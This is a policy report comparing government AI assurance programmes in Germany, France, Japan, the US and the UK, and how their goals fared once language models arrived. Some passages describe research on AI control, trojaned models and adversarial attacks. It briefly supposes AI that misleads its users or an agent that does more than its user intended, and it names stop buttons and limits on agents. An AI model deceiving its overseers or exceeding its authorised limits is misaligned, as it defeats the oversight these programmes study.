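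With the correction's margin of 8 pixels, the first box contains the person, but the second grows to 66 pixels and its overlap score drops to 0.61. The car would then avoid more empty road than it needs to. Widening the boxes also doesn't help when the detector misses a pedestrian altogether, so the assurance case needs a separate claim about missed people, with its own evidence.

Cheng and colleagues first wrote their argument semi-formally, then translated it into statements for a theorem prover, which checks every logical step. The translation exposed missing claims and mathematical concepts, as well as a limitation of the Dempster–Shafer rules, which engineers use to combine degrees of belief in such arguments. The gaps matter for the whole German approach because an expert can find an argument in ordinary language convincing without noticing that a step is missing.

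### Results and a successor

Fraunhofer IAIS reported that, by its end, the project had created an industry consensus on how to build an evidence-based safety argument. The partners planned to take the results to ASAM, a standards organisation, and to the committee working on ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles. Agreement among competing car makers is valuable because an authority cannot easily judge a different style of argument from each of them, but it does not measure how safe their systems are. Fraunhofer IAIS's *KI-Absicherung* (2020) gave the project's aims as safeguarded AI modules and standard interfaces, whereas the institute's closing account is mostly about the method and gives no figure for how safe the pedestrian detector became.

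The project ended before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but its work was still needed. A later project, Safe AI Engineering, again builds its method around a pedestrian detector, using real and synthetic data in three increasingly complex use cases, according to Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe AI Engineering*. The three-year project costs €34.5 million, half of it public money. It aims to create a new standard for safeguarding AI-based vehicle functions and to help the authorities that approve them, according to DLR's *Trustworthy autonomy*.

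The task in Safe AI Engineering is still to recognise people in traffic, although Fraunhofer IKS lists the complexity of modern AI models among the difficulties. The project appears to continue the old goal rather than extend it to foundation models. Other German projects may well have taken up foundation models.

### France's Confiance.ai

France launched Confiance.ai in 2021 with money from its France 2030 investment plan, as part of a national "Grand Challenge" on making AI-based systems secure, reliable and certifiable. Nearly fifty companies, laboratories and start-ups took part. They wanted a method to guide engineers through the whole development of an AI component for a critical system, covering robustness, explainability and reliability. The programme ended in September 2024, according to ActuIA's *Confiance.ai*.

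The industrial partners supplied about a dozen use cases. These included detecting objects for self-driving cars, landing aircraft autonomously, predicting from sensor readings when a machine will need maintenance, and inspecting manufactured parts without damaging them. In nearly all the use cases, a tester can compare the system's output with a correct answer. One use case, sentiment analysis, involved text, but it is also normally a classification task, as in TrojAI's 2021 rounds.

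Confiance.ai's work included generative AI by about the third year. IRT SystemX's *Confiance.ai reveals its tool-based methods* reports that Air Liquide, the industrial gas company, used it to make an automatic bottle counter, which helps the company track its stock, more reliable in bad weather. Generative AI can help with such a problem by producing pictures of bottles in rain or snow, which are tedious to collect, though artificial snow may not be similar enough to real snow for a neural network. Assured Autonomy's researchers faced a similar problem with generated pictures of a taxiway.

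In this example, generative AI was a tool for improving an ordinary image model, and Air Liquide did not have to show that the generator itself was trustworthy. It is unclear when the programme began working on the assurance of language models, or how much effort it put into this. The named use cases suggest that language models were not central to the programme.

The programme produced more than 130 methodological guidelines and about 50 software tools. Its partners hoped the method would become a de facto standard worldwide. After the programme ended, they agreed to maintain the results, continue the research and promote industrial use across Europe. A new European Trustworthy AI Association now maintains the open-source methods and tools.

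On this evidence, the French goal also expired, though a modest supplement on language models may have accompanied it. The method will probably stay useful longer than some of the tools. An engineer whose product contains a language model still has to define its intended use, choose tests and monitor the product, but a tool that measures an image classifier's robustness to small pixel changes is of little use for that work.

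### Japan's guideline for machine learning

Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) started with a document that it could revise, a voluntary guideline for companies on managing the quality of machine learning. NEDO, a government agency that funds industrial research, paid for the work from fiscal year 2018 to 2023, and the economy ministry has funded it directly since then, according to AIST (2024). A committee of researchers and company experts published the first edition in June 2020. The fourth edition, AIST's *機械学習品質マネジメントガイドライン* (2023), appeared in December 2023.

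AIST's *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* divides quality into three layers. The top layer is what the whole product must achieve for its users. The second, external quality, is what the machine-learned part must contribute to that. The third, internal quality, covers what a developer can inspect and improve directly. The second edition (2022), which is available in English, has three external qualities (avoiding risk, performing well and being fair) and nine internal ones, including the coverage and uniformity of the data and the correctness and stability of the trained model.

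For example, the developer of a pedestrian detector might list three kinds of weather, three levels of light and four kinds of pedestrian, which gives 36 combinations. Good coverage means having enough pictures of each combination, including children in fog at night. Uniformity means that the whole dataset reflects how often the car will meet each one. The two can conflict. If children in fog at night make up 0.1% of real encounters, a representative set of 10,000 pictures contains about ten of them, and adding 500 more improves coverage but makes the set less representative.

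*マルチモーダルAIのセーフティと共通基盤*, a set of slides by AIST manager Oiwa (2026), explains this emphasis on data. In ordinary software, each part of the program corresponds to part of the specification, so a tester can check them against each other. A neural network's parameters have no such structure. The guideline's solution was to design the data from the specification, then test the model with data designed the same way.

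### What the guideline for generative AI changed

A company that buys access to a language model did not design the model's training data and usually cannot see it. AIST first dealt with this in an annex to the fourth edition. *機械学習品質マネジメントにおける AI の新潮流への対応* identifies two new problems. The first is that responsibility is now divided between the company that trains the foundation model and the companies that build products on it. The second is that the model may reproduce its training data almost word for word, whereas a classifier can return only a label. AIST advised product developers to choose models whose makers disclose enough information for them to manage quality.

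In May 2025, AIST published a separate guideline, *生成 AI 品質マネジメントガイドライン* (2025). It covers products built around a language model but not the training of the model itself. AIST gives two reasons for this. First, few companies can train a leading model, so most readers will be using someone else's. Second, a foundation model has so many possible uses that very few quality requirements apply to all of them, and meeting those few would not show that the model is suitable for any one use.

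| | Machine learning guideline | Generative AI guideline |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer manages | The trained model and its data | The product around a bought-in model |
| Basis for judging quality | Data designed from the specification | The product's functional requirements |
| Main means of control | Better data, retraining | Prompts, filters, document search, limits on tools |
| Possible outputs | Labels or values known in advance | Free text, images and actions |
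| Top-level qualities | Three in the second edition | Ten |

The ten qualities come mostly from SQuaRE, an international family of standards for ordinary software. They include reliability, security, maintainability and safety, with privacy and fairness added. Under these headings, AIST put several more specific qualities that suit language models, including output consistency and controllability. Output consistency means that repeating the same input should produce answers that do not contradict each other. Controllability is needed because an agent may do far more than its user intended. People must be able to stop it, if necessary with what AIST calls a big red emergency stop button.

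Much of the practical advice concerns software outside the model. An input filter removes requests that the model should not receive, and an output filter is the last check before an answer reaches the user. Another language model sometimes works well as the filter, but the developer then has to assure its quality too. Tools need checks while the product is running, because the model selects which outside service to contact and what to send, and the developer cannot guarantee in advance that every choice will be harmless.

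AIST kept the older guideline's process for working out what fairness requires in a given product, but the old measures of fairness only work for systems that make decisions. For instance, a bank can compare a loan classifier's approval rates, and if it approves 60% of men and 45% of women, the bank has a gap of 15 percentage points to explain. A system that drafts letters has no approval rate. Developers can test its language model with standard questions about stereotypes, but AIST warns that these may miss problems in the actual product. A model may answer sensibly when someone asks whether men or women should do the housework, then give a biased answer about which of them should hand in a particular form at work.

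The new guideline also deals mainly with only four of the 13 risks that AIST takes from a report for the 2024 AI summit in Seoul: faulty products, unfairness, loss of privacy and breach of copyright. It does not treat the four kinds of malicious use in detail, since a voluntary guideline would not stop people who mean harm. It discusses the other five, including loss of control and damage to the labour market, only in general terms. Some of these five come from systems that work as specified, and AIST defines quality as meeting requirements, so better quality management would not prevent them.

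In the guideline, AIST uses the SQuaRE qualities as a checklist, leaves out the standard's measurements, and expects each developer to decide which qualities matter for the product. This is reasonable for a document that has to cover both a translation service and an agent, but it is also a practical weakness, because two companies could follow the guideline and reach very different levels of safety.

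### Guidelines side by side

AIST kept the older guideline and plans to revise it separately from the newer one. AIST says the older advice on designing test data and running tests applies unchanged when a company uses a language model as a classifier, for example to sort complaints into five categories. In May 2026 AIST was still teaching the older guideline to working engineers, with some lectures on generative AI, according to its *AI品質マネジメント講座 第7期のご案内* (2026).

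A third, AIST's *マルチモーダル AI 品質マネジメントガイドライン* (2026), covers systems that take in pictures and text and produce text. AIST published it on 30 March 2026. NEDO paid for it under a project that ran until 31 March, according to AIST's *NEDO Consignment Business Research and Development on AI Safety Enhancement*. The guideline uses five external qualities, the three from the second edition plus privacy and security.

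Its main new idea is a four-level scale for locating errors in how a system connects words with pictures. At the first level, the system recognises that a picture contains a bear. At the second, it matches the colour blue to the tie, and at the third, it recognises that the cat is chasing the mouse. At the fourth, it recognises an abstract concept, such as a festival. If a system that writes product descriptions gives the wrong colour, the fault is at the second level, and the developer knows what kind of data or check to add. A system can do well on all four levels and still give dangerous advice, so the scale helps diagnose errors but does not replace the five qualities.

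AIST therefore added to its original goal, and did so more clearly than TrojAI. It kept the guideline for classifiers and wrote new ones for other kinds of system as they came into use. This was possible partly because the guidelines don't require anyone to pass a test, so a new edition takes little more than the committee's time and some research. The guidelines have still lagged behind the technology. The 2025 guideline describes agents briefly and leaves most of their quality management to a later revision, and the 2026 guideline excludes them. The 2026 guideline also leaves security to its next edition, although researchers have already reported many attacks on such systems.

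### The case for a narrow goal

There are good reasons for Germany's decision to stay with pedestrian detection, though it may look like a failure to keep up. A car still has to avoid people, and an approval authority needs evidence about that car. AIST's point about foundation models supports the decision, because if general qualities cannot show that a system is fit for a particular use, someone has to make the argument for that use. A narrow goal also makes exact work possible. Everyone agrees on what the widened box must contain, so the proof about it is only a few symbols long, whereas a chatbot's developer has no equivalent of the box.

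The German Research Foundation still funds such work. It is paying €6.1 million for research on how AI in automated vehicles can deal with uncertainty, according to THI's *More safety for automated driving*. The research began in January 2026 and will last at least five years.

The main objection is that car makers may stop using separate pedestrian detectors. A single large model could turn camera images into steering commands without drawing boxes around pedestrians. The evidence about box errors would then be useless, as would the margin and the proof that depends on it. The top-level safety requirement would remain, because the car must still keep a safe distance from people, and testers could measure that distance directly on a test track or in a simulator. The German goal is therefore worth keeping as long as it concerns the safety of pedestrians, but researchers who define it by the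 accuracy of the boxes may have to start again if car makers drop the detector.

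## Programmes designed after language models arrived

People who planned programmes after OpenAI released ChatGPT could expect the leading systems to change again before those programmes ended. The systems did change within a year and a half of the start of Safeguarded AI, a programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research much as DARPA does. DARPA has tried to prepare AI Forge for such a change by revising its list of research problems every six months.

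### BENGAL, AIQ and SABER

IARPA's BENGAL (Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations) programme deals with the weaknesses of large language models. Each team chooses a subject area, classifies the ways a model can fail or mislead people in that area, and develops tools to find and reduce those failures. A team can add new kinds of failure to its classification if models change. But results from teams with different classifications are hard to compare, as they were in XAI after its managers dropped the common test problems.

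DARPA's AI Quantified (AIQ) programme aims to provide guarantees about what an AI system can do. It combines mathematical theory with testing, for uses in defence, intelligence, manufacturing and medicine, according to *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) by the software company Kitware. Kitware has a $3.7 million contract to run the tests and build a toolkit for them.

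A change in model design could affect the theory more than the tests. Suppose a theorem guarantees an error rate below 5% for any model of a certain design that meets some condition. If developers switch to another design, the theorem may no longer apply, while testers can run the same tasks on the new model at once. The tests alone, however, would show only how the model did on those tasks.

DARPA's benchmark project at the University of Maryland and New York University covers consistency and generalisation as well as robustness. A consistent model gives the same answer when a user rewords the question. If a tester asks 100 questions in two wordings each and the two answers match for 90 questions, the model is 90% consistent on that test. Anyone can repeat this measurement on any question-answering system, whatever its design.

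DARPA announced SABER, its programme for attacking military AI systems to find their weaknesses, more than two years after ChatGPT's release, but SABER focuses on models that interpret data. New chatbots would therefore affect it very little. A general model that replaced a drone's vision module and also planned its flight would matter more, but a skilled team of attackers could presumably learn to test that too.

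IARPA and DARPA do not appear to have published results for BENGAL, AIQ or SABER against stated targets, so it is too early to judge the programmes.

### AI Forge and the 2025 AI Action Plan

In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called for DARPA to lead a technology programme to advance AI interpretability, AI control systems and adversarial robustness. DARPA was to work with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST. The resulting programme is AI Forge, and its three research priorities come directly from the plan. DARPA's June 2026 report, *AI Forge*, divides them into 15 research problems.

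DARPA justifies public funding by arguing that military systems need qualities that companies have little commercial reason to develop, such as evidence strict enough for certification. Companies may have more reason to develop them than this suggests, since they also lose money if attackers take over their customers' agents. DARPA says it wants to complement commercial work and avoid duplicating it.

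**Interpretability** means making an AI system's behaviour understandable to people. XAI mostly explained a single label or move, whereas AI Forge also has to explain why an agent took a series of actions. DARPA wants methods that identify causes, including those of failures that appear only after many steps. It also wants software to produce explanations automatically, because experts cannot study every model by hand. However, it warns that this could yield "fluent but unfaithful narratives". The last problem in this group is how to evaluate scientific results from a system whose knowledge exceeds that of human experts.

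**AI control** covers ways to make a system reliably do what its operator intends. The five problems here follow a system through its life:

- building models that recognise their own uncertainty and ask for guidance
- recording where every component came from, including code that other AI systems wrote
- setting limits on an agent's actions and permissions
- correcting an agent while it is working
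- designing evaluations that predict how an agent will perform in use.

The evaluations are meant to support an assurance case, as in Assured Autonomy and KI-Absicherung.

**Adversarial robustness** was also GARD's subject, but its teams defended mostly against published attacks. AI Forge adds opponents who probe a system repeatedly and adapt, possibly using AI of their own, and groups of agents in which an attacker controls some members. The third problem is tampered training data. Like TrojAI's planners, DARPA doubts that anyone can check all the data used to train a large model, but it also wants training methods that limit the damage. The fourth problem concerns systems that keep learning while in use, and the fifth is developing common measures of robustness.

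DARPA gives each of the 15 problems a "driving question" and a description of the desired result, but no numerical target. Leaving out targets avoids GARD's difficulty, in which even a perfect defence could miss the target, and it makes sense where nobody yet has a good measure. But AI Forge could end up like XAI, with useful work and no agreed way to judge whether it was enough. Contracts with individual teams may still contain targets.

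### Year-long projects and a changing list

AI Forge funds only university-led research. In its June 2026 request for information, *AI Forge Program*, DARPA expected to make several awards a year, each worth $750,000 to $3 million or more and lasting up to a year. The request received nearly 130 responses, according to DARPA's programme page, *AI Forge*.

GovSignals' *About AI Forge* explains the procedure for applicants. GovSignals is the company that operates the programme's online platform.

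1. A university submits one five-page proposal, which must address one problem from the current list.
2. A governing council, led by DARPA with NSF as co-lead, invites some of the teams to present their ideas at a pitch day.
3. The council chooses the winners, and Riverside Research, which administers the awards, negotiates the contracts.
4. Each team works for 12 months and then demonstrates its results to the council.

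Each first-round project could receive up to $1.5 million in total. Gunning had expected to pay each XAI team about that much per year, and XAI lasted four years.

*Frontier AI for National Security*, a slide deck by programme manager Marge (2026), contrasts "rigid" multi-year procurement with AI Forge's six-month cycles. Calls come roughly every six months but a project lasts a year, so a team will still be working on its original problem when DARPA next revises its list of problems, and probably at the revision after that. The delay was much longer in GARD, whose 48 months would have allowed eight revisions.

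Short projects also have drawbacks. A team that must demonstrate something within a year has good reason to avoid problems that need three years of work, and slow paperwork leaves less time for research. DARPA seems aware of the paperwork problem, since it asked universities whether they had ever completed a government subcontract within 30 days of selection.

The list of problems has already changed. GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum* still listed 15 in late August 2026, after the first call had closed. By October, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* listed nine for the second cycle and a fourth priority, assurance.

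| Priority | Problems in June 2026 | Problems in the second cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Five: causes of behaviour, failures after many steps, automatic explanation, agents, evaluating scientific results | Two: predicting failures, establishing their causes |
| Control | Five: responding to the operator's intent, origin of components, limits on agents, correction during use, predictive evaluation | Three: keeping agents within authorised limits, responding to changed objectives, controlling automated research |
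| Adversarial robustness | Five: tampered data, adaptive attackers, groups of agents, continual learning, common measures | Two: withstanding adaptive attackers, keeping AI secure and available after a compromise |
| Assurance | None | Two: verifying scientific results beyond human expertise, keeping the case for trusting a system up to date |

Some of the changes mainly regroup the problems. Evaluating scientific results, for example, moved from interpretability to assurance. Automated research, which in June was one example under limits on agents, became a separate problem. Tampered training data and continual learning no longer have their own entries, though a proposal on either might fit under a broader heading. Researchers whose first proposals failed may resubmit revised versions, but only if these match the new list.

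The new problems are also more general. "Predict emerging failure" could apply to almost any AI system, so it should remain relevant when the technology changes. But its breadth also makes it harder to tell when someone has solved the problem.

The programme has no results to assess yet. In August 2026, GovSignals counted 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published outcomes.

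### The role of the AI companies

DARPA drew up the June list after a workshop in January 2026. The workshop brought together chief AI officers from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies and eight unnamed companies that develop leading AI models. Marge also places the companies on a scientific advisory board. The arrangement is meant to give university teams computing power and credits for using the companies' models. The companies can expect early access to software, contact with talented researchers and a share in the resulting intellectual property, which DARPA wants released under permissive open-source licences.

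This should make the wait to work on current models shorter than it was for TrojAI. But credits normally let researchers send prompts and read the answers, without access to a model's parameters. That would be enough to study failures visible from outside. A team that wants to trace causes inside a model may still have to use an open-weight one, unless a company makes a special arrangement. GovSignals tells applicants only that the first round uses cloud access, with no fixed limit on computing for each project.

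The companies' role in choosing the problems is harder to defend. DARPA tells them that they can "help shape the verification infrastructure" for future AI, which includes tests that their own products may have to pass. Under GARD, no organisation could both develop defences and build the testbed. AI Forge has some protection against undue influence, since the council, not the companies, approves projects, and open licences would let outsiders examine the tools. Even so, a list of problems based on consensus with the companies could leave out questions they would rather avoid.

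If the leading systems changed completely within two years, DARPA could revise the list about four times and the companies could supply the new models, so the goals would probably stay current. The greater danger is that difficult work would stop halfway, because a team has no guarantee of a second year and its problem may no longer be on the list. Some of AI Forge's problems could easily need more than one year-long project, as defending image classifiers has.

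### Safeguarded AI as ARIA planned it

ARIA published its plan for Safeguarded AI in early 2024. The revised plan, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), dates the programme from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. The programme's budget is £59 million.

ARIA's original idea, explained in its *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call*, was to keep powerful AI inside a secure facility and use it to produce narrower applications, each with a mathematical guarantee of safety for its intended use. ARIA called the mechanism a gatekeeper and hoped that a successful demonstration would help persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only in this way.

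The work had three parts. Researchers in the first would build mathematical tools for describing a system, stating what counts as safe and checking proofs. The second, funded by a single award of £18 million, was to develop the machine learning needed to use those tools. Teams in the third would apply the results to physical systems such as power grids and supply chains.

A proof certificate shows how such a guarantee can work. Suppose a controller keeps a machine at a set temperature, and e is the number of degrees by which the temperature is wrong. Someone proposes the function

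V(e) = e².

V is zero at the set temperature and positive everywhere else. If every step of the controller also makes V smaller by at least a fixed proportion, the temperature must approach the target. Say each step multiplies the error by 0.8. Then

V(0.8e) = 0.64e²,

which is 36% smaller than before. A machine that starts 5 degrees off is 4 degrees off after one step and 3.2 after two.

Finding a suitable function by hand may be hopeless for a neural network that controls a power grid. Ammann expects AI to do the searching and a small, trusted program to check the result, which is usually far easier than finding it. The check does not require trusting the AI or knowing how it works. A proof from a new kind of model would have to pass the same check, so this part of the goal does not depend on the type of AI that writes the proofs.

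As with Assured Autonomy's proofs, people still have to judge whether the description of the system is accurate and whether the safety requirement is the one they want. A valid proof that a firewall blocks every connection on a list is of little use if the list omits the dangerous ones. If the controller is a very large network, checking the certificate may run into the same limits of scale as the verification tools.

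### What ARIA cut and enlarged

In November 2025, ARIA stopped the selection for the £18 million award shortly before applications closed. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained the decision in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, showed the same trend. He thought many of the abilities the award was meant to develop would soon arrive without ARIA's help.

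Dalrymple told colleagues that he would probably select no winner. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" and the chief executive agreed. Dalrymple had not realised that they could stop so late, which suggests that even a flexible agency benefits when someone raises the option.

ARIA moved the £18 million, about 30% of the programme's budget, to the mathematical tools. It widened their purpose from physical control systems to software, computer hardware and scientific models, among other things. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, divides this enlarged part into four areas:

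- theory, to extend the range of systems that researchers can describe mathematically
- infrastructure, so that many AI agents can store, search and check proofs together
- ways for people to direct the agents and examine their work
- social questions, such as who decides what level of risk is acceptable.

In a 2024 tender notice, ARIA planned two phases for the third part of the programme, with an estimated two to four groups receiving significant funding in the second. In early 2026, it dropped the second call and shifted the main focus to cybersecurity. Existing projects could finish, and ARIA considered extending a few of the best.

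According to ARIA's web page *Safeguarded AI*, the original demonstration assumed that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, but ARIA concluded that events had proved this wrong. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. ARIA therefore decided to help society withstand powerful AI, starting by making software harder to attack.

ARIA still believes in mathematical guarantees, but its statement that its "conviction in the vision" has not changed understates how much the programme's purpose did. The first plan was meant to influence how the world deploys powerful AI, while the second is mainly about building trustworthy software and other systems in a world where such AI is already available. In the terms used for the older programmes, ARIA rewrote the goal, and it documented the change more openly than any of them did.

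The reasoning about the cancelled award seems sound, because a specialised model takes time to train and a better general one may appear before it is ready. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line scientific program on its own, a job that would take a human engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. Dropping the second call for physical applications is more debatable, because power grids and supply chains still need assurance. One team had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes. Ammann keeps physical systems as a later aim, once the tools improve.

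### Early work on cybersecurity

Some evidence suggests that the new goal is achievable. Under HACMS, an earlier DARPA programme, researchers used formally verified software in real vehicles, including a helicopter that can carry a crew. The verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. Proofs for larger software have traditionally taken far more human effort, and ARIA hopes AI will reduce that effort.

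ARIA is now funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. They range from software for containing AI agents to protection for code on millions of Android devices. *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA's call for proposals, asks teams to work in eight-week cycles and accepts applications at any time, with quarterly reviews. A team could therefore switch to a better model after a few weeks without changing what it has to prove. It is too early to say whether these projects will succeed on software of realistic size.

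### If the leading systems changed again

AI Forge and Safeguarded AI both allow for change, but in different ways.

| | AI Forge | Safeguarded AI |
|---|---|---|
| Start | June 2026 | Mid-2024 |
| Length | One-year projects, with new calls about every six months | Until the end of 2027, with eight-week cycles in the cybersecurity work |
| What researchers try to assure | Mainly foundation models and agents | Software, hardware and control systems, including some with neural networks |
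| Numerical goals | None for the research problems | None for the size or number of systems to verify |
| Provision for change | A new list of problems every six months | Regular review of what counts as ambitious |
| Access to current models | Credits and computing power for university teams | Teams can use general models as they improve |

Another large change in AI within two years would change the systems that AI Forge has to assure. For Safeguarded AI, a better model would mostly be a better tool for writing proofs. Safeguarded AI's current goal is therefore more durable than AI Forge's, but it leaves much of AI Forge's problem unsolved, because a proof that a firewall works does not show that a language model gives safe medical advice.

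Safeguarded AI still depends on some assumptions about future models. Its method does not require blind trust in AI, but AI that tried to mislead its users would be much less helpful in writing requirements and explaining proofs. Ammann therefore lists as an open question whether developers can still steer leading models reasonably well through 2030. She has also left open whether to hold another call for applications in 2027, which will depend on how quickly AI extends the range of systems that researchers can verify.

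## How different kinds of milestone held up

The programmes set their goals in different ways, and some goals suited language models much better than others. In the table, "unknown" marks a gap in the public record, and "none known" does not rule out unpublished work. The table leaves out BENGAL, AIQ and SABER, for which the agencies have published no results against targets.

| Programme | Dates | First systems covered | Main form of goal | Who could change it | First known work on large language models | Outcome |
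|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XAI | 2017–21 | Classifiers, simulated agents | Effect on users | DARPA's manager, with the evaluator | None known | Expired, partly met |
| Assured Autonomy | 2018 to at least mid-2022 | Vehicles with learned parts | Demonstration, with illustrative figures | DARPA, with measures proposed by bidders | None known | Expired, scores unpublished |
| GARD | About 2020–24 | Image, sound and video models | Fixed and relative scores | DARPA, in contract talks or between phases | Papers by individual teams, 2023 | Narrowed, scores unpublished |
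| TrojAI | 2020–24 | Image classifiers | Score relative to guessing | IARPA, at each stage | Test round, April 2024 | Supplemented |
| SAIL-ON | 2019 to about 2023 | Game-playing agents, image recognition | Relative scores | DARPA, in the middle of each phase | None known | Expired, main scores unpublished |
| KI-Absicherung | 2019–22 | Pedestrian detectors | Published method | Unknown | None known | Expired, with a similar successor |
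| Confiance.ai | 2021–24 | Mostly industrial image and sensor models | Published method | Unknown | Unclear; some generative AI by about year three | Expired, perhaps with a small supplement |
| AIST's guidelines | 2018 onwards | Machine-learned parts of products | Published method | AIST's committee | Annex to the fourth edition | Supplemented |
| Safeguarded AI | 2024–27 | Power grids and other physical systems | Demonstration | ARIA's programme director and executives | From the start, as a tool | Rewritten |
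| AI Forge | 2026 onwards | Foundation models and agents | Research problems without target figures | A council led by DARPA, about every six months | From the start | Too early to say |

### Fixed scores

GARD scored defences with a fixed formula, DFOM, and by the last phase a defence had to recover more than 95% of the accuracy lost to an attack. The formula doesn't refer to images, but it suited classifiers because accuracy measures both safety and usefulness. A classifier that labels every picture a stop sign, for example, scores badly because it is wrong about most of them.

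A tester could apply the formula to a chatbot by replacing accuracy with the share of harmful requests it refuses. If the chatbot refuses 95% without an attack (N), 20% under attack (P) and 80% with a new defence (M), DFOM is 0.60/0.75 = 0.80. A defence that makes the chatbot refuse every request has M = 1.00 and scores 0.80/0.75 = 1.07, which is above the supposedly perfect score of 1.00. The tester would need a second target for how well the chatbot answers ordinary requests.

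In the GARD announcement, DARPA also defines N − M, the accuracy still missing after a defence, and warns that this score can look good when both the attack and the defence are weak. If an attack lowers accuracy only from 90% to 88% and the defence does nothing, N − M is just two points, while DFOM correctly scores the defence at zero.

### Progress relative to a baseline

GARD's other score, DIBD, compared each new defence with a standard one, so the target's difficulty depended on how well the standard defence worked. Language models add another difficulty because developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and an outside tester may have no undefended version on which to measure P.

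SAIL-ON's PTI also depended on the baseline. An agent that wins 50% of its games after a rule change scores 0.63 if the baseline wins 30%, but only 0.50 if the baseline is a language model that also wins 50%.

TrojAI's baseline was guessing, which never improves. If a share π of the models contain trojans, the target is

−½ × [π ln π + (1 − π) ln(1 − π)].

If 10% of the models are trojaned, for example, the target is 0.163. The formula works for any kind of model, and the testers always knew which models were trojaned because they had planted the trojans themselves. IARPA therefore didn't need a new formula for language models. However, the April 2024 round had only 12 test models, with trojans that were easy to find, so meeting the target meant less than in the large image rounds.

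### Working demonstrations

A demonstration stays relevant as long as someone needs the task done. Aircraft still have to stay on the taxiway, so language models did not make Assured Autonomy's demonstration obsolete. Its weakness was that DARPA published no figures for how reliably the aircraft performed.

A US fusion energy programme shows how managers can make a demonstration more exact. The Department of Energy pays private companies a fixed amount for each agreed milestone they reach. *Retrospective on the Design and Implementation of the Milestone-Based Fusion Development Program* (Hsu, Wurzel and Subramanian, 2026) describes how officials would not accept a goal such as building and testing a magnet. They asked each company what performance would convince it that a major technical risk was resolved, and wrote that figure into the milestone.

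A demonstration can also lose its purpose even if it works. ARIA's gatekeeper demonstration was partly meant to persuade companies, and even a successful one would have had much less influence once those companies had made high-risk AI openly available anyway.

### Measured effects on users

XAI's measures were potentially the most durable, because they concerned people rather than models. A tester could show users 100 answers from a chatbot, half of them wrong, and count how often they accept the right answers and reject the wrong ones. The same test works for an image classifier with a heatmap and for a language model with written explanations.

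DARPA made little use of this advantage. It set no pass mark, and the teams' studies differed too much to compare directly. Moving to language models would also have made the studies more expensive. Anyone can check the label on a picture of a truck, but researchers studying medical advice would need a doctor to judge and sort the answers before the study began.

### Published methods

KI-Absicherung's main product was a method for arguing that a system is safe, and AIST's was a guideline. A new kind of model doesn't make either wrong, though parts of them may stop being useful. AIST's guideline held up best because the institute kept a committee and funding to revise it after the first edition.

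GARD also left behind methods and tools. In December 2021, DARPA described a collection of self-study materials that taught researchers to avoid common mistakes when testing their own defences. This training may well stay useful for longer than the defences, since researchers still overestimate how robust their systems are.

But publishing a method is easier than making a system safe. An agency can meet the goal by putting a document or software online, even if few people use it. TrojAI's managers, for instance, opened their leaderboard to outsiders, but Reese and colleagues say they had hoped for more engagement with other researchers. Its datasets were more successful, because researchers elsewhere used them to develop new methods.

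### What happened when ARPA-E changed milestones

The AI programmes are too few and too poorly documented to show whether changing milestones generally helps. Better data comes from ARPA-E, an energy research agency that the US government modelled on DARPA. Its practices are also relevant to Safeguarded AI because ARIA's founding chief executive was one of ARPA-E's first programme directors, according to *People, Places & Things* (2026).

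Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney, working as consultants for the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), analysed anonymised records that ARPA-E provided from its first six years. The average project received $2.3 million. Every quarter, each project's programme director reviewed the results with the research team and rated the project green (on track), yellow (behind but able to recover) or red (a major milestone missed, and recovery in doubt). The director could lower, postpone or drop a milestone that had proved too ambitious, or make later milestones harder if one had been too easy.

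| What happened | Result |
|---|---|
| Projects with at least one milestone added or deleted | At least 45% |
| Projects with such changes in a quarter or more of their reporting periods | 17% |
| Average change in length | Half a year longer |
| Average change in budget | $0.2 million more |
| Projects ended early | 25 of 440 |
| Projects with at least one change of director | 70% |

The true share of projects with changed milestones was probably higher than 45%, because the database did not mark changes to a milestone's target or due date. The share that ended early is also uncertain. It is 6% of 440 projects, but would be 11% if the number of completed projects was 234, as reported elsewhere in the same chapter.

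A project rated red had a 34% chance of a better rating in the next quarter. Ending every project at its first red rating would therefore have stopped some that later recovered. But the director who gave the rating could also make the milestones easier, so a better rating didn't necessarily mean better research.

The review found no sign that changes of director harmed projects, even after allowing for type of organisation, award size and planned length. This is mildly reassuring about XAI, GARD and TrojAI, which all changed managers.

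Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold ‘em*, found that staff changed timelines especially often and responded more strongly to poor performance than to good. Projects that staff had shortened or cut were less likely to produce early results than others that ended up a similar size. Goldstein and Kearney conclude that managing projects this way limits the risk of funding uncertain research. That is plausible if the projects were already weak when staff cut them, but losing money or time may itself have reduced the results.

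ARPA-E did not readily stop projects. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2018) show in *Funding Breakthrough Research* that budgets and timelines were more likely to grow than shrink. They argue that the ARPA approach suits only missions with measurable goals, and cite a 2010 battery programme as an example. Teams had to project a storage cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour to win funding, and this figure later became the industry's usual benchmark. ARPA-E could revise a team's milestones without giving up this overall target. The AI programmes had no comparable figure that both buyers and researchers used.

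This evidence has serious limits. ARPA-E did not systematically record why it changed milestones, and there was no control group of similar projects whose milestones stayed fixed. The measures of success were mostly short-term, such as papers, patents and the agency's own ratings, and none concerned AI assurance.

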